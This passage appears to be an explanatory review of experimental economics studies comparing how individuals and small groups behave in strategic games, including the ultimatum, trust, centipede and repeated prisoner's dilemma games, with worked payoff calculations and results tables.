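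"Selfish" may be the wrong word for how groups behave. In a column reposted by Naked Capitalism (2019), researchers describe the "joy of destruction" game, in which players can harm an opponent without gaining anything. A purely selfish or skilful player would leave the opponent alone. Yet groups harmed their opponents more often than individuals did, and the researchers could not explain the difference by beliefs about the opponent or a wish to reciprocate.

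Behnk, Hao and Reuben (2017), in *Partners in Crime*, found something similar when players sent messages to a receiver. Two senders treated the receiver worse than a single sender did, both by lying and by sending messages that were honest but unfavourable. In a later version of the work, *Shifting normative beliefs* (2022), they asked players what they thought was acceptable and what they expected senders to do. Adding a second sender made the antisocial choices more acceptable to everyone, including the receivers, but did not change what people expected to happen. Having a partner seems to change what people think they may do, since better reasoning would not produce that pattern.

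### Guessing and signalling: reasoning without generosity

In the guessing game, or beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100. Whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average, usually two thirds, wins a fixed prize.

If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all reason this way and guess 33, the best guess is 22. Repeating the reasoning leads to zero, the only equilibrium. Kindness matters little in this game because players can only predict the others' guesses well or badly.

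Kocher and Sutter (2005), in *The Decision Maker Matters*, compared individuals with small groups over several rounds. The two did not differ in the first round, but from the second to the fourth, groups chose lower numbers and adapted faster to what the others had done. Kocher and Sutter conclude that groups learn faster but are not smarter as such. When groups played against individuals, the groups earned significantly more. Their higher earnings are better evidence of skill than their low numbers, because a player who picks zero while everyone else is still guessing around 30 loses. Groups won by predicting their opponents' choices. Kugler and colleagues add that larger groups approach zero faster than smaller ones.

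In a signalling game, one player knows something the other doesn't, such as its own costs, and takes an action the other can see. The second player must work out what the action reveals before responding. In an experiment by David Cooper and John Kagel (2005), groups of two played more strategically than individuals. They also applied what they had learned when the payoffs changed, which individuals failed to do. Kugler and colleagues attribute this to groups being better at putting themselves in the other player's position.

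Groups also have an advantage in some problems with no opponent. *Conversable Economist*, a blog by the editor of the journal that published Charness and Sutter's review, gives the example of Linda, a former student activist. People have to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85% of individuals in early research chose it. The blog reports that the error rate drops when people answer in groups of two or three. One member who sees why the second answer is wrong can usually convince the others.

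This advantage depends on having an answer that people recognise as correct once someone says it, and many decisions don't have one. In their review, Kugler and colleagues describe the evidence on group rationality outside games as mixed. They cite a study by Glen Whyte in which groups were more likely than individuals to put further money into a failing project.

### Ultimatum, trust and centipede: both at once

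In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A second player who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a selfish first player who understands this offers almost nothing. Individuals typically offer 40% to 50% of the sum.

*Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game* (Bornstein and Yaniv, 1998) reports two experiments in Israel, each with 80 male students. In each experiment, 20 students played as individuals and 60 played in groups of three. In the first, individuals demanded an average of 51% of the money for themselves and groups demanded 61%. In the second, which hid the offers even from the experimenters, individuals demanded 56% and groups demanded 67%.

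Bornstein and Yaniv also looked at refusals, because groups could make low offers either from competitiveness or from a better understanding of the game. If groups were more competitive, they should be less willing to accept a bad deal. If they understood the game better, they should offer less but also accept smaller offers. Across both experiments, groups and individuals each refused one offer in twenty. The only individual who faced an 80–20 split turned it down, whereas three groups accepted one. Bornstein and Yaniv conclude that groups are more rational rather than more competitive.

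Two refusals in forty offers are little evidence, and Charness and Sutter also consider the number of observations too small for firm conclusions about the second player. Accepting a small offer takes a willingness to put money ahead of fairness or revenge more than it takes cleverness, so the result fits groups being more selfish about as well as it fits their being more intelligent. Bornstein and Yaniv also suggest that the proposing groups may have thought they needed to satisfy only a majority of the other group.

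The trust game separates the motives better. The first player sends any part of a sum to the second, and the experimenter triples the amount sent. The second player then decides how much to return. That decision is essentially a dictator game, while the first player's decision also depends on how much they expect to get back.

Kugler and three colleagues found in 2007 that groups of three sent less than individuals, expected less in return, and gave back only slightly less, which suggests mainly weaker trust. James Cox (2002) found that groups sent about as much as individuals but returned significantly less, which suggests weaker concern for others. Neither experiment found that groups were more generous.

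In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pile of money, which ends the game, or pass. Suppose the pile starts at 5 euros and doubles with each pass, and the player who takes gets 80% while the other gets 20%. The first player can take 4 euros immediately. If she passes and her opponent takes, she gets 2 euros, but if her opponent also passes, she can take 16. Because the game has a last turn, backward induction implies that she should take on her first turn.

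Individuals rarely follow the game-theoretic prediction that players in a centipede game will stop at the first turn. In an earlier experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, only 37 of 662 games ended there. In *Individual and Group Decisions in the Centipede Game*, Bornstein, Kugler and Ziegelmeyer found that groups of three stopped significantly earlier than individuals, though they didn't follow the theory fully either.

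Whether stopping early is good strategy depends on the opponent. In the example above, passing once earns more on average unless the opponent is more than about 86% likely to take the money straight away. A good strategist would often pass against the trusting individuals in McKelvey and Palfrey's experiment, but taking the money early makes more sense against a group that is inclined to stop.

Bornstein and colleagues therefore also used a pile that stays the same size. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* explains that a little altruism can account for passing when the pile grows, because passing can benefit both players. A constant pile removes that reason, so people who still pass are more likely to be making a mistake. Groups stopped earlier in this version too. Kugler and colleagues take this as a sign that groups make fewer reasoning errors as well as being less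 altruistic.

### What the two reviews concluded in 2012

Kugler and colleagues judged that most experiments show groups behaving more in line with "rational and selfish predictions" than individuals do. Charness and Sutter (2012) reached much the same view in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*. They found that biases, cognitive limits and social considerations influence individuals more than groups, and warned that choices people make alone may be a poor guide to what groups will do. *Team Decision Making* (Kocher, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2024) examines the role of teams in organisations, where committees, boards and work teams make most decisions.

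The agreement between the 2012 reviews is less informative than it looks. Game theory's standard prediction assumes that players reason perfectly and care only about themselves, so a group that comes closer to it than an individual does may be reasoning better, acting more selfishly, or both. The reviews are also not independent, because Kocher and Sutter ran several of the main experiments together and each co-wrote one of the reviews.

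A choice can also be better for the group that makes it and still contribute to a worse result for everyone. Conversable Economist uses the trust game to illustrate this point from Charness and Sutter's review. If the first player has 10 euros and sends all of it, the second receives 30 and can return half, which leaves each with 15. A first player who expects a selfish response sends nothing, and they end up with 10 and 0. In the centipede example, two players who always take at the first opportunity get 4 euros and 1 euro, whereas two passes would have given them 16 and 4.

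Kugler and colleagues allow two exceptions to their conclusion. Groups may become less selfish when generosity could bring large gains and the worst outcome isn't too bad, as in the gift-exchange game. They may also become less rational in highly competitive settings such as auctions, where the winner often pays more than the prize is worth. The auction evidence is weak. Charness and Sutter note that in one of the main experiments groups overbid significantly more in only one of four treatments, and that in another the difference was not significant. In a company takeover experiment, groups made better bids than individuals.

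### When skill leads to restraint

The evidence that groups reason better is clearer, because it comes from games where kindness has almost no role. In some of these games, groups earned more than the individuals they played against. But the games pose problems that people can solve by learning from feedback or by argument, and groups had no advantage in the first round of the guessing game. The evidence that groups care less about others is less consistent. Groups gave less in one dictator experiment, returned less in some trust games and were more willing to do harm, but these differences seem to depend on how the members communicate.

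In an experiment by Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans (2009), which Kugler and colleagues describe, players decided how much to extract from a resource. Groups were less short-sighted than individuals when they had the resource to themselves, but competed harder than individuals when several users shared it. A group that conserves its own resource well can therefore still do badly at conserving a shared one. This doesn't prove that the groups cared less about the others, because competing harder may be good strategy when other users are likely to take too much.

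Better reasoning should help when the players' interests coincide. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter compared groups with individuals in six coordination games, in which players do well by matching each other's choices. Groups coordinated more efficiently and earned more. But Garza, Becker and Kugler (2011) found that groups defected more than individuals in the stag hunt, even though greed is no reason to defect in that game. Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson found that a group's choice in the stag hunt depends heavily on its voting rule.

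Groups have also held back where standard theory predicts they would use their advantage. *Who acts more like a game theorist?* (Müller and Tan, 2011) studied a market in which one firm sets its output before the other. The theory predicts that the first firm will produce a lot, forcing its rival to produce less. Groups in that position produced less than individuals did, and less than the theory predicts for a single round.

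## Long experiments with individuals: the players who keep cooperating

Backward induction implies that selfish players never cooperate in a game with a known last round, but real people often do. In a typical ten-round match (one complete run of the repeated game against the same opponent), two strangers cooperate for most of the rounds and stop cooperating near the end. To compare individuals with groups, we need to know why individuals cooperate at all and whether they still do so after hundreds of matches.

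### Why a selfish player might cooperate

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a little doubt about the opponent can be enough for selfish players to cooperate. Suppose Ann and Bob are both selfish, but Ann thinks there is a small chance that Bob can only play tit-for-tat. If Bob defects first, Ann learns that he is selfish, because a tit-for-tat player never defects first. By backward induction, both then defect in every remaining round. Bob therefore does better to imitate a tit-for-tat player as long as many rounds remain.

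Ann has a reason to cooperate too. Suppose she gets 0 in each round when both defect, 1 when both cooperate, and a negative payoff b when she cooperates and Bob defects. If she cooperates until Bob first defects and then defects for good, he can exploit her only once. With n rounds left and a chance q that Bob plays tit-for-tat, she can expect a total of at least qn + b. If q is 10%, b is −1 and 50 rounds remain, that is at least 4. If she instead defected from now on, she would get the temptation payoff once and 0 afterwards, for a total of 2 if the temptation payoff is twice the payoff for mutual cooperation.

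The number of rounds with any defection therefore has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and on Ann's doubt, but not on the length of the game. With the numbers above, nobody defects until at most 83 rounds remain, excluding any equilibrium that is worse for both players than another. That guarantees over 900 rounds of cooperation in a game of 1,000 rounds, but none in a game of ten. Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose, so cooperation may last much longer than the proof guarantees.

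The argument works even if Ann knows that Bob is selfish, provided that Bob isn't sure she knows. Bob then pretends to be a tit-for-tat player, and Ann pretends to believe him because she benefits from the pretence too.

Doubt about the opponent's preferences supports cooperation less reliably than doubt about the opponent's strategy. In a second version of the model, each player suspects that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, as in a stag hunt. Cooperation until near the end is then one equilibrium, but the players can also defect throughout. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both defect from the start.

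Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory in 1993 by including a computer opponent that played tit-for-tat. *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, reports that people cooperated most when they had a 50% chance of facing the computer in any match. A later experiment by Cox and colleagues fits the theory less well. Cooperation rose when they showed some players how their opponents had behaved in an earlier game, even though this information should have removed much of the doubt that sustains cooperation.

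### How cooperation unravels

In Kreps and colleagues' model, suspecting that the other player might be a committed cooperator is enough to sustain cooperation, even if nobody is one. But people who play many matches can find out whether the suspicion is justified. If everyone turns out to be selfish, they should defect earlier in each successive match.

The early experiments gave conflicting results about whether players defect earlier as they gain experience. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 matches of ten rounds in the 1980s, and the average round in which players intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth match to 7.4 in the last. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, the first defection came later with experience.

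Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explained the disagreement by re-analysing data from five experiments with 340 players and running a new one. Beginners play erratically, switching between cooperation and defection. With practice they settle on threshold strategies, cooperating as long as the opponent does until some chosen round and then defecting whatever happens. The average first defection moves later as the erratic early defections disappear, but among pairs that have established cooperation it moves earlier. Embrey and colleagues found this unravelling in every version of the game in their own experiment, although it was often very slow.

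In the new experiment, students at New York University played up to 30 matches. The researchers varied the number of rounds, how tempting it was to defect and how dangerous it was to cooperate. They summarised each version by its SizeBAD (the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting). This is how likely the opponent must be to play grim trigger before grim trigger earns more than always defecting. The lower it is, the less trust a player needs in order to cooperate. The SizeBAD values below follow from the experiment's payoffs, and the cooperation rates come from the second half of the matches.

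| Version | SizeBAD | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh payoffs, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Harsh payoffs, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Mild payoffs, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Mild payoffs, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |

First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two versions with the same SizeBAD, though matches in one were twice as long as in the other. Longer games therefore seem to encourage cooperation because it has more time to benefit the players, rather than because people find it hard to reason backwards through more rounds. Even in the most favourable version, cooperation most often broke down about one round earlier for every ten matches played. Thirty matches took about an hour and a half, which is too short to show where the process ends.

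### A month of prisoner's dilemmas

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had the same 113 people play for a month. They recruited the players in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. In August 2015, the players logged in at the same time on twenty consecutive weekdays and played twenty ten-round matches a day. A computer paired them at random for every match, and they never learned whom they were playing. In each round, both players got 5 if they both cooperated and 3 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other player got 1.

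Ninety-four people finished. On average, they each played 375 matches and earned about $107, including a $20 bonus for finishing. Those who dropped out had played much like those who stayed.

On the first day, over 80% of players cooperated in the first round of a match, compared with 40% to 60% in most earlier experiments. This is probably partly because the payoffs were mild (the game's SizeBAD is only 11%) and the matches were long. Over the following days, cooperation rose further in the early rounds and fell in the ninth and tenth, as players began to defect a little earlier in each match. The distribution of first defections changed significantly from each day to the next until day 7, after which the researchers detected no further change.

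Cooperation in the last two rounds of each match declined slightly over a day's twenty matches, but most of the decline had disappeared when the players came back the next day. Across all rounds, the cooperation rate stayed above 84% for the whole month.

### Who kept cooperating, and what it cost them

Some players did not take part in the unravelling. Throughout the month, 15% to 20% of matches had no defections. Such a match requires both players to be willing to cooperate to the end. If 40% of players are willing to do so, random pairing will match two of them 16% of the time.

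For every match, Mao and colleagues then worked out which of eleven strategies best fitted each player's recent behaviour. Ten of the strategies were to start defecting in a particular round, from round 1 to round 10, and the eleventh was to cooperate to the end unless the opponent defected. By day 7, these strategies accounted for more than 99% of play. From day 7 onwards, 36 of the 94 players followed the fully cooperative strategy in at least 80% of their matches. The researchers called them resilient cooperators because they kept declining to defect first even after losing money by it. If an opponent defected, they defected for the rest of the match.

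The players' accounts agree closely with this classification. In a final survey, 38 people said they had deliberately cooperated as long as their partner did, and 33 of them were among the 36. Some mentioned the other player's welfare, and others fairness or guilt. A few thought cooperation was in their own interest over so many matches, and some gave no reason. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people played against robots, also found a persistent bias towards cooperation, which was related to differences between people other than reasoning ability. If people show the same bias towards a machine, kindness to the opponent is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

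Resilient cooperators earned about as much as everyone else on the first day, but significantly less on every later day. When two of them played each other, each earned 50 points from the match. When a resilient player's partner defected in the last round, the resilient player got 46 points and the partner got 52.

Many players who looked resilient at first gave up. One wrote that "it became evident that I was only being cheated over and over", and described defecting in the tenth round, then in the ninth and finally in the eighth. A one-day experiment would therefore have overestimated the number of resilient cooperators.

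### Why the unravelling stopped

The majority took advantage of the resilient players but also depended on them. A player who defects early to get ahead of other selfish players loses several rounds of profitable cooperation if the opponent turns out to be resilient.

In a simplified calculation from the payoffs, the incentive to defect ever earlier disappears at about round 8. Suppose 40% of players are resilient and all the others defect from round 9. A selfish player who defects from round 8 gets 48 points against either type of opponent. One who waits until round 10 gets 52 from a resilient opponent but only 44 from the rest, an average of 47.2, so defecting earlier earns more. If the others already defect from round 8, defecting from round 7 earns 46, the same as the average for waiting until round 10. If the others defect from round 7, waiting earns more than defecting from round 6.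 In the experiment, the average first defection among the non-resilient players settled at about round 8.2.

Mao and colleagues simulated a fuller version of this reasoning on a computer with 100 artificial players. The selfish players learned from their past opponents how common each strategy was, and usually chose whatever paid best. When no players were resilient, cooperation unravelled back to the first round within 400 matches. When 40% were resilient, cooperation stabilised after 100 to 150 matches, equivalent to five to eight days of the experiment, and remained stable for 4,000 matches.

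The simulations also showed a sharp change when about 10% of players were resilient. Cooperation collapsed entirely below that share, while selfish players defected later as the share rose above it. The payoffs suggest the same threshold, because when every selfish player defects from the start, cooperating until the last round earns more than defecting only if more than 10% of opponents are resilient.

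Embrey and colleagues also simulated long-run play, using artificial players modelled on their students, and got a less hopeful result. In the version most favourable to cooperation, first-round cooperation was still above 80% after 1,000 matches, but cooperation was slowly declining. Removing the most cooperative players made only a limited difference. In the other versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

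Mao and colleagues' conclusion seems better supported for their own game, because their players' behaviour stayed level for thirteen days. Embrey and colleagues extrapolated from at most 30 matches, about as many as Mao and colleagues' players completed in a day and a half. Embrey and colleagues accept that cooperation might stabilise with more experience, and their game was also less favourable to it. But the resilient players in Mao and colleagues' simulation never give up because the researchers programmed them that way, and real ones might have given up in a second month. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found that simulated cooperation could appear to settle at a partial level for a long time before dying out.

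The assumption that selfish players learn what to expect is better supported. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked people to predict their opponents' actions and found that the predictions were generally accurate.

### One altruist among several players

Resilient cooperators happened to be present in the month-long experiment. To measure their effect, researchers have to add or remove one, as Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) did in *Who Saves us From Risk?*, using an investment game at Beijing Normal University. Four players each put between 1 and 20 units into a common pool. One of them, the agent, drew a card that either tripled or halved the pool. The agent then took a share, and the other three split the rest equally. The players took turns as agent. The researchers called a player an altruist if, after most losing draws, that player took less than the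 others received.

In the first experiment, 118 sets of four players went through forty draws. By the end, players who were not the agent were still investing an average of 6.9 units in sets that included an altruist, compared with 3.4 in sets where all four usually favoured themselves. That comparison can't show what caused the difference, so the researchers then replaced one member of each set with a confederate. When the confederate was the agent in a selfish set, the other players invested about 5 units if the confederate was altruistic, compared with 3 when the confederate was selfish. Players joined by an altruistic confederate also became less greedy when sharing out losses, but they did not invest more when one of them was the agent.

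The second experiment gives better evidence that a single altruist can sustain cooperation more widely. Sixty-five people each played with three simulated partners, whose behaviour the researchers had copied from the first experiment. Average investment fell from 7.4 to 5.3 units when one of the partners was an altruist, and from 6.9 to 3.5 when all three were selfish. By the end, people in the altruist condition were investing about as much with the two selfish partners as with the altruist. The gap between the two conditions is only just statistically convincing, because the researchers used one-sided tests. The selfish partners in the altruist condition also came from sets that had contained an altruist, and they may have been more generous than those in the all-selfish condition, which could explain part of the gap.

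A larger experiment suggests that groups often need more than one such person. In *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025), 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages played ten rounds in groups of five, choosing how much to contribute to a common fund. Contributions separated early into a high path and a low one, and few players switched later. Switches from high to low were more common than the reverse. A village was likely to end on the high path if about 60% of its players had contributed more than average in the first few rounds.

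This 60% is not comparable with the 10% in Mao and colleagues' simulations. In a two-person match, a resilient player can punish a defector without hurting anyone else, but someone who stops contributing to a common fund hurts all the other players, including those who contributed.

### If such people had to decide in groups

All these players decided alone. Real groups in repeated games start warily and then cooperate more. A hypothetical example shows why a group's decision rule could matter as much as its members' characters.

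Suppose 40% of people are resilient, groups of three form at random, and each member votes for what they would do alone. If it takes a majority to defect first, a group is resilient when at least two members are, which is true of 35% of groups. If a single vote is enough to defect first, all three members must be resilient, which is true of 6%. If defecting first takes all three votes, one resilient member is enough to prevent it, and 78% of groups have at least one. The last column applies the same payoffs and reasoning as before to a population of such groups.

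| Votes needed to defect first | Groups that never defect first | Where unravelling would stop |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | Nowhere: cooperation collapses |
| Two | 35% | About round 7 |
| Three | 78% | Last round |

The same people could therefore sustain cooperation almost to the end or not at all. The contrast is greater in larger groups. In groups of nine, at least one member is resilient in 99% of cases, a majority are resilient in 27%, and all nine are resilient in fewer than one in a thousand.

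Members of real groups also influence each other. In the study by Morgan and Tindale described earlier, a lone member who wanted to compete prevailed far more often than one who wanted to cooperate. If the rates in that study applied here, and unanimous groups did what their members wanted, the share of resilient groups under majority rule would fall from 35% to about 24%. That is still enough to prevent a complete collapse in this game, but would not be in one that required more trust.

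### Small stakes and recoverable losses

The 40% figure comes from one game and one set of people. Mao and colleagues expect the share of resilient cooperators to change with the payoffs and the length of the match, but they varied neither. Their players also knew how long the experiment would last, and could guess that they would meet the same people again without recognising them. Suri, one of the researchers, concludes in a post titled *Does cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravel after ridiculously many repeated plays?* that a "closed population" with enough resilient cooperators may not need punishment, rewards or a choice of partners. Whether this is also true when newcomers keep arriving is an open question.

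The players earned about $4.50 a day, so they gave up little money by acting on principle. The Honduran villagers played for more, taking home between $3.75 and $11 in a region where people live on about $2 a day. Many of them still cooperated to the end, so cooperation does not depend on the stakes being trivial. But the villagers could not lose money they already had.

Perhaps more important, players in these experiments could always make up their losses in later rounds. A resilient cooperator who was betrayed got 1 point instead of 5, could defect for the rest of the match, and had a new partner within minutes. Kreps and colleagues' argument also depends on the loss from a single betrayal being small compared with the gains from the rounds that follow. If one betrayal lost a player as many points as fifty rounds of cooperation could earn, a player who saw a 10% chance of facing a tit-for-tat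 opponent would need more than 500 remaining rounds before the formula guaranteed any gain from cooperating. If the betrayal ended the game for the victim, the victim could not retaliate, and neither the theory nor the month-long experiment shows how many people would still refuse to defect first.

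## Repeated games: groups start warily and then cooperate more

Groups in the standard psychology experiment played a single match, which gave them little time to find out whether competing paid. The individuals in the month-long experiment had hundreds of matches, but each of them decided alone. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2023) had groups play a series of matches, each against a new opponent, and recorded the messages members exchanged before choosing. Groups cooperated less than individuals at first, but more after several matches.

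### Pairs of students who had to agree

The players were Ohio State University undergraduates. In some sessions, 104 students played individually against each other, and in others, 116 students played in 58 groups of two against other groups. Nobody could send messages to an opponent, but partners stayed together for the whole session and could talk to each other by private computer chat. Each partner entered a choice, which took effect once the two choices matched. In most sessions, they had two minutes to agree in each of the first two rounds of a match and 40 seconds in later rounds. According to the instructions in Cooper and Kagel's online appendix, the computer would pick one partner's choice at random if they still disagreed when time ran out. Partners agreed more than 99% of the time.

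After each round there was a 90% chance of another, so a match lasted ten rounds on average. The groups got through 6 to 12 matches and the individuals, who were quicker, 12 or 13. Both had the same randomly drawn match lengths, and the comparisons below cover only the matches that both completed. The payoffs for each round, in units worth 0.4 cents, were:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
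|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 105 (R) | 5 (S) |
| Defect | 175 (T) | 75 (P) |

Each member of a group received the full amount, so having a partner cost nothing. The average student took home about $45.

### How much trust the game requires

Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger. A player who defects gains 70 at once (175 instead of 105) and loses 30 in every later round (75 instead of 105). If the chance of another round is δ, the player can expect δ/(1−δ) more rounds, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

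30 × δ/(1−δ) ≥ 70,

which means that δ must be at least 0.7. At 0.9 the player can expect nine more rounds, and defecting costs 270 to gain 70.

This calculation shows that cooperation can last between players who already expect it from each other. Whether strangers should risk it depends on the game's SizeBAD, which follows from the expected totals for a whole match:

| | Opponent plays grim trigger | Opponent always defects |
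|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1,050 | 680 |
| Always defect | 850 | 750 |

These four totals are ranked as in a stag hunt, although each round is a prisoner's dilemma. Grim trigger earns 200 more than always defecting if the opponent also plays grim trigger, and 70 less if the opponent always defects. If p is the chance that the opponent plays grim trigger, then grim trigger has the higher expected payoff when 200p is greater than 70(1−p). The two strategies are equal at p = 70/270, or about 26%, which is the game's SizeBAD.

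A player should therefore cooperate if they think one opponent in three is willing to cooperate, but not if they think only one in five is. Cooperating required less trust in the month-long experiment, where the SizeBAD was 11%, and more in three of the four versions that Embrey and colleagues tested.

### A slow start and a faster rise

Cooper and Kagel mainly report how often both sides cooperated in the first round of a match:

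| | First match | Last match compared |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 19.2% | 36.5% |
| Groups | 10.3% | 55.2% |

These figures count only pairs in which both sides cooperated, so the share of players who cooperated was higher. If pairing was random, roughly a third of the groups cooperated at the start and three quarters at the end.

The evidence that groups start warily is weaker than the evidence that their cooperation rises more. With 58 groups there were only 29 pairings in the first match, so 10.3% is 3 pairings out of 29, compared with 10 out of 52 for individuals. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The rise in cooperation was statistically significant for groups but not for individuals, although the difference between the two rises was only weakly significant in a cautious test on session averages. Regressions in Cooper and Kagel's appendix give firmer support.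 Allowing for the length of earlier matches and players' past experience of defection, they estimate that mutual cooperation grew about four percentage points per match faster among groups.

Groups that opened a match with cooperation also earned more in it, averaging 91 per round compared with 83 for groups that opened with defection. For individuals, the averages were 90 and 85. Both groups and individuals thus had a reason to move towards cooperation, and groups moved further.

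### What the partners wrote to each other

In the first match, 55% of groups planned to defect throughout. The most common reason, given by 42% of these groups in the opening round, was distrust of the other side, according to assistants who classified the messages. One group reasoned that its opponents were bound to defect, so it should defect too and get 75 rather than 5. Another 20% were short-sighted, for example looking only at the 175 on offer or being content with 75 a round. A further 19% discussed how their choice would affect later rounds but defected anyway.

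Many groups then noticed that they and their opponents would both do better by cooperating, but they had no way to tell them so. One student complained that "if we could just send them like one sentence we'd have it made". The usual solution was to cooperate alone for a round or two and hope the other side would understand, which Cooper and Kagel call leading by example. This was the reason for 53% of the switches to cooperation that groups made on their own initiative, and for 75% of those made in the middle of a match. In 24% of cases, the group wanted to find out what sort of opponent it had, rather than to influence it.

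The payoffs made cooperating first a reasonable risk. A group stuck in mutual defection loses 70 by cooperating alone for one round. If the opponent follows from the next round on, the group gains 30 in each of the nine further rounds it can expect, for a total of 270. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the opponent is more than 26% likely to follow, the same figure as SizeBAD. If the attempt fails, the group faces the same calculation again, presumably with less trust in its opponent.

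Groups could badly mistime their attempts to cooperate. One group defected for two rounds and then cooperated alone for two. It defected again in the fifth round, just as its opponents began to cooperate. In the sixth, it returned to cooperation while they went back to defecting. Both groups cooperated in the seventh round and kept cooperating after that.

Cooper and Kagel point out that these groups were trying to coordinate with their opponents rather than relying on their opponents' kindness. The groups that led by example expected to earn more by doing so. This gives little support to the idea that discussion makes groups cooperate by letting fair-minded members restrain the rest.

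Few groups worked out in advance how they would respond to everything an opponent might do. Most began with a simple plan, such as cooperating a few times and stopping if the other side didn't join in, and improvised after that. Some planned to defect at about the tenth round because they thought the match was due to end, though every round had the same 10% chance of being the last.

Most studies infer players' strategies from their choices alone, using a standard statistical method. This can be misleading, because groups that seemed to be copying their opponent as a policy were often improvising. Applied to the groups' fifth to seventh matches, the method attributed 66% of play to versions of tit-for-tat and 9% to versions of grim trigger. Judging by the groups' discussions, the shares were 16% and 51%.

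### Why groups kept to cooperation

Twenty of the 32 groups that planned to defect throughout the first match had a cooperative strategy in their last one. Only 3 of the 26 that began with a cooperative strategy defected throughout their last match. Individuals switched between cooperation and defection more.

After opening one match with defection, individuals opened the next with cooperation 25% of the time and groups 19%. After opening with cooperation, individuals opened the next match with defection 20% of the time and groups 9%. If those rates stayed constant, about 68% of groups and 56% of individuals would eventually open with cooperation. With random pairing, both sides would then cooperate in 46% of first rounds between groups and 31% between individuals, close to the actual averages of 43% and 29% in the later matches.

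Cooper and Kagel conclude that groups learned to cooperate faster than individuals. These rates suggest a slightly different account, because groups that started by defecting were, if anything, slower than individuals to try cooperation. Groups seem to have cooperated more mostly because they kept cooperating once they had tried it.

Groups were also steadier within a match. Among pairs of groups that cooperated in the first round, 1.4% had stopped by the third, compared with 16% of pairs of individuals. The messages suggest that this was because partners who disagreed about changing course usually didn't change. After a round of mutual cooperation or mutual defection, partners who discussed only a change went ahead with it 54% of the time. Those who discussed both changing and staying as they were changed 13% of the time.

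Groups' tendency to leave things alone wasn't necessarily good judgment, because it sustained mutual defection as well as cooperation. Groups abandoned mutual defection at a rate of 1.7% per round, compared with 5% for individuals. A group that started badly with an opponent was therefore more likely than an individual to keep defecting until the match ended. It helped groups that each new match was against a stranger.

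### A partner with no say

Groups might behave differently because their members talk and decide together, or because each member's choice affects someone else's earnings. To separate these explanations, Cooper and Kagel ran four more sessions in which one student made every decision and a partner, who could watch but not communicate, received the same payoff.

| Both sides cooperate in the first round | First match | Last match compared |
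|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 26% | 44% |
| Deciders with a silent partner | 25% | 56% |
| Groups | 16% | 68% |

Deciders with a silent partner did not differ significantly from individuals in how much they cooperated or how fast they learned. Their outcomes were no steadier either, changing 1.89 times per match, compared with 1.29 times for individuals and 0.87 times for groups. The figures for individuals and groups differ from those above because they come only from sessions with the same match lengths as the silent-partner sessions.

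So responsibility for a partner's earnings does not seem to explain the groups' behaviour. It could still have had a modest effect. Cooperation rose by 31 percentage points with silent partners and by 18 among individuals, and four sessions are too few to rule out that this difference is real. The discussion and the need to agree probably explain most of the groups' behaviour. Cooper and Kagel could not separate their effects, because partners can't agree on a choice without communicating somehow. They cite other experiments in which one-way messages, or exchanges of proposed choices without reasons, did not reproduce the advantage groups gain from open discussion.

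### When everyone knows the last round

Kagel and McGee (2016) had earlier used the same payoffs and students from the same university in matches of exactly ten rounds. SizeBAD is again 26%, because ten was also the average length in the later experiment. But when the length is fixed, selfish players who reason by backward induction should defect from the start.

Groups started out less cooperative than individuals but ended up more cooperative. Cooper and Kagel report that both sides cooperated in the first round of the first match in 12% of pairings between groups and 46% of pairings between individuals. By the last match compared, the rate had risen to 52% for groups and fallen to 38.5% for individuals. The groups' wary start is much clearer in this game than in the indefinitely repeated one. Over 90% of the groups that defected at the start did so mainly for safety.

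Groups cooperated more as they gained experience, while individuals cooperated less. The groups' increase is more surprising because they had less to gain from cooperating. In the early matches, opening with cooperation raised an individual's expected total by 92 but a group's by only 22, because a group was more likely to meet a defector.

Groups moved towards cooperation in this game. If they were better strategists in the textbook sense, they should have moved towards defection faster than individuals. A more plausible explanation is that groups learned what worked against the opponents they met, much as they did in the guessing game. These figures cover only the first round, so they don't show whether groups begin to defect sooner than individuals as the last round approaches.

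### When cooperation can fail by accident

In all these games, players could see exactly what their opponents had chosen. Cason and Mui (2019), in *Individual versus group choices of repeated game strategies*, studied an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with noise. Chance sometimes turned an intended choice into its opposite, so a player who saw a defection couldn't be sure the opponent had meant it.

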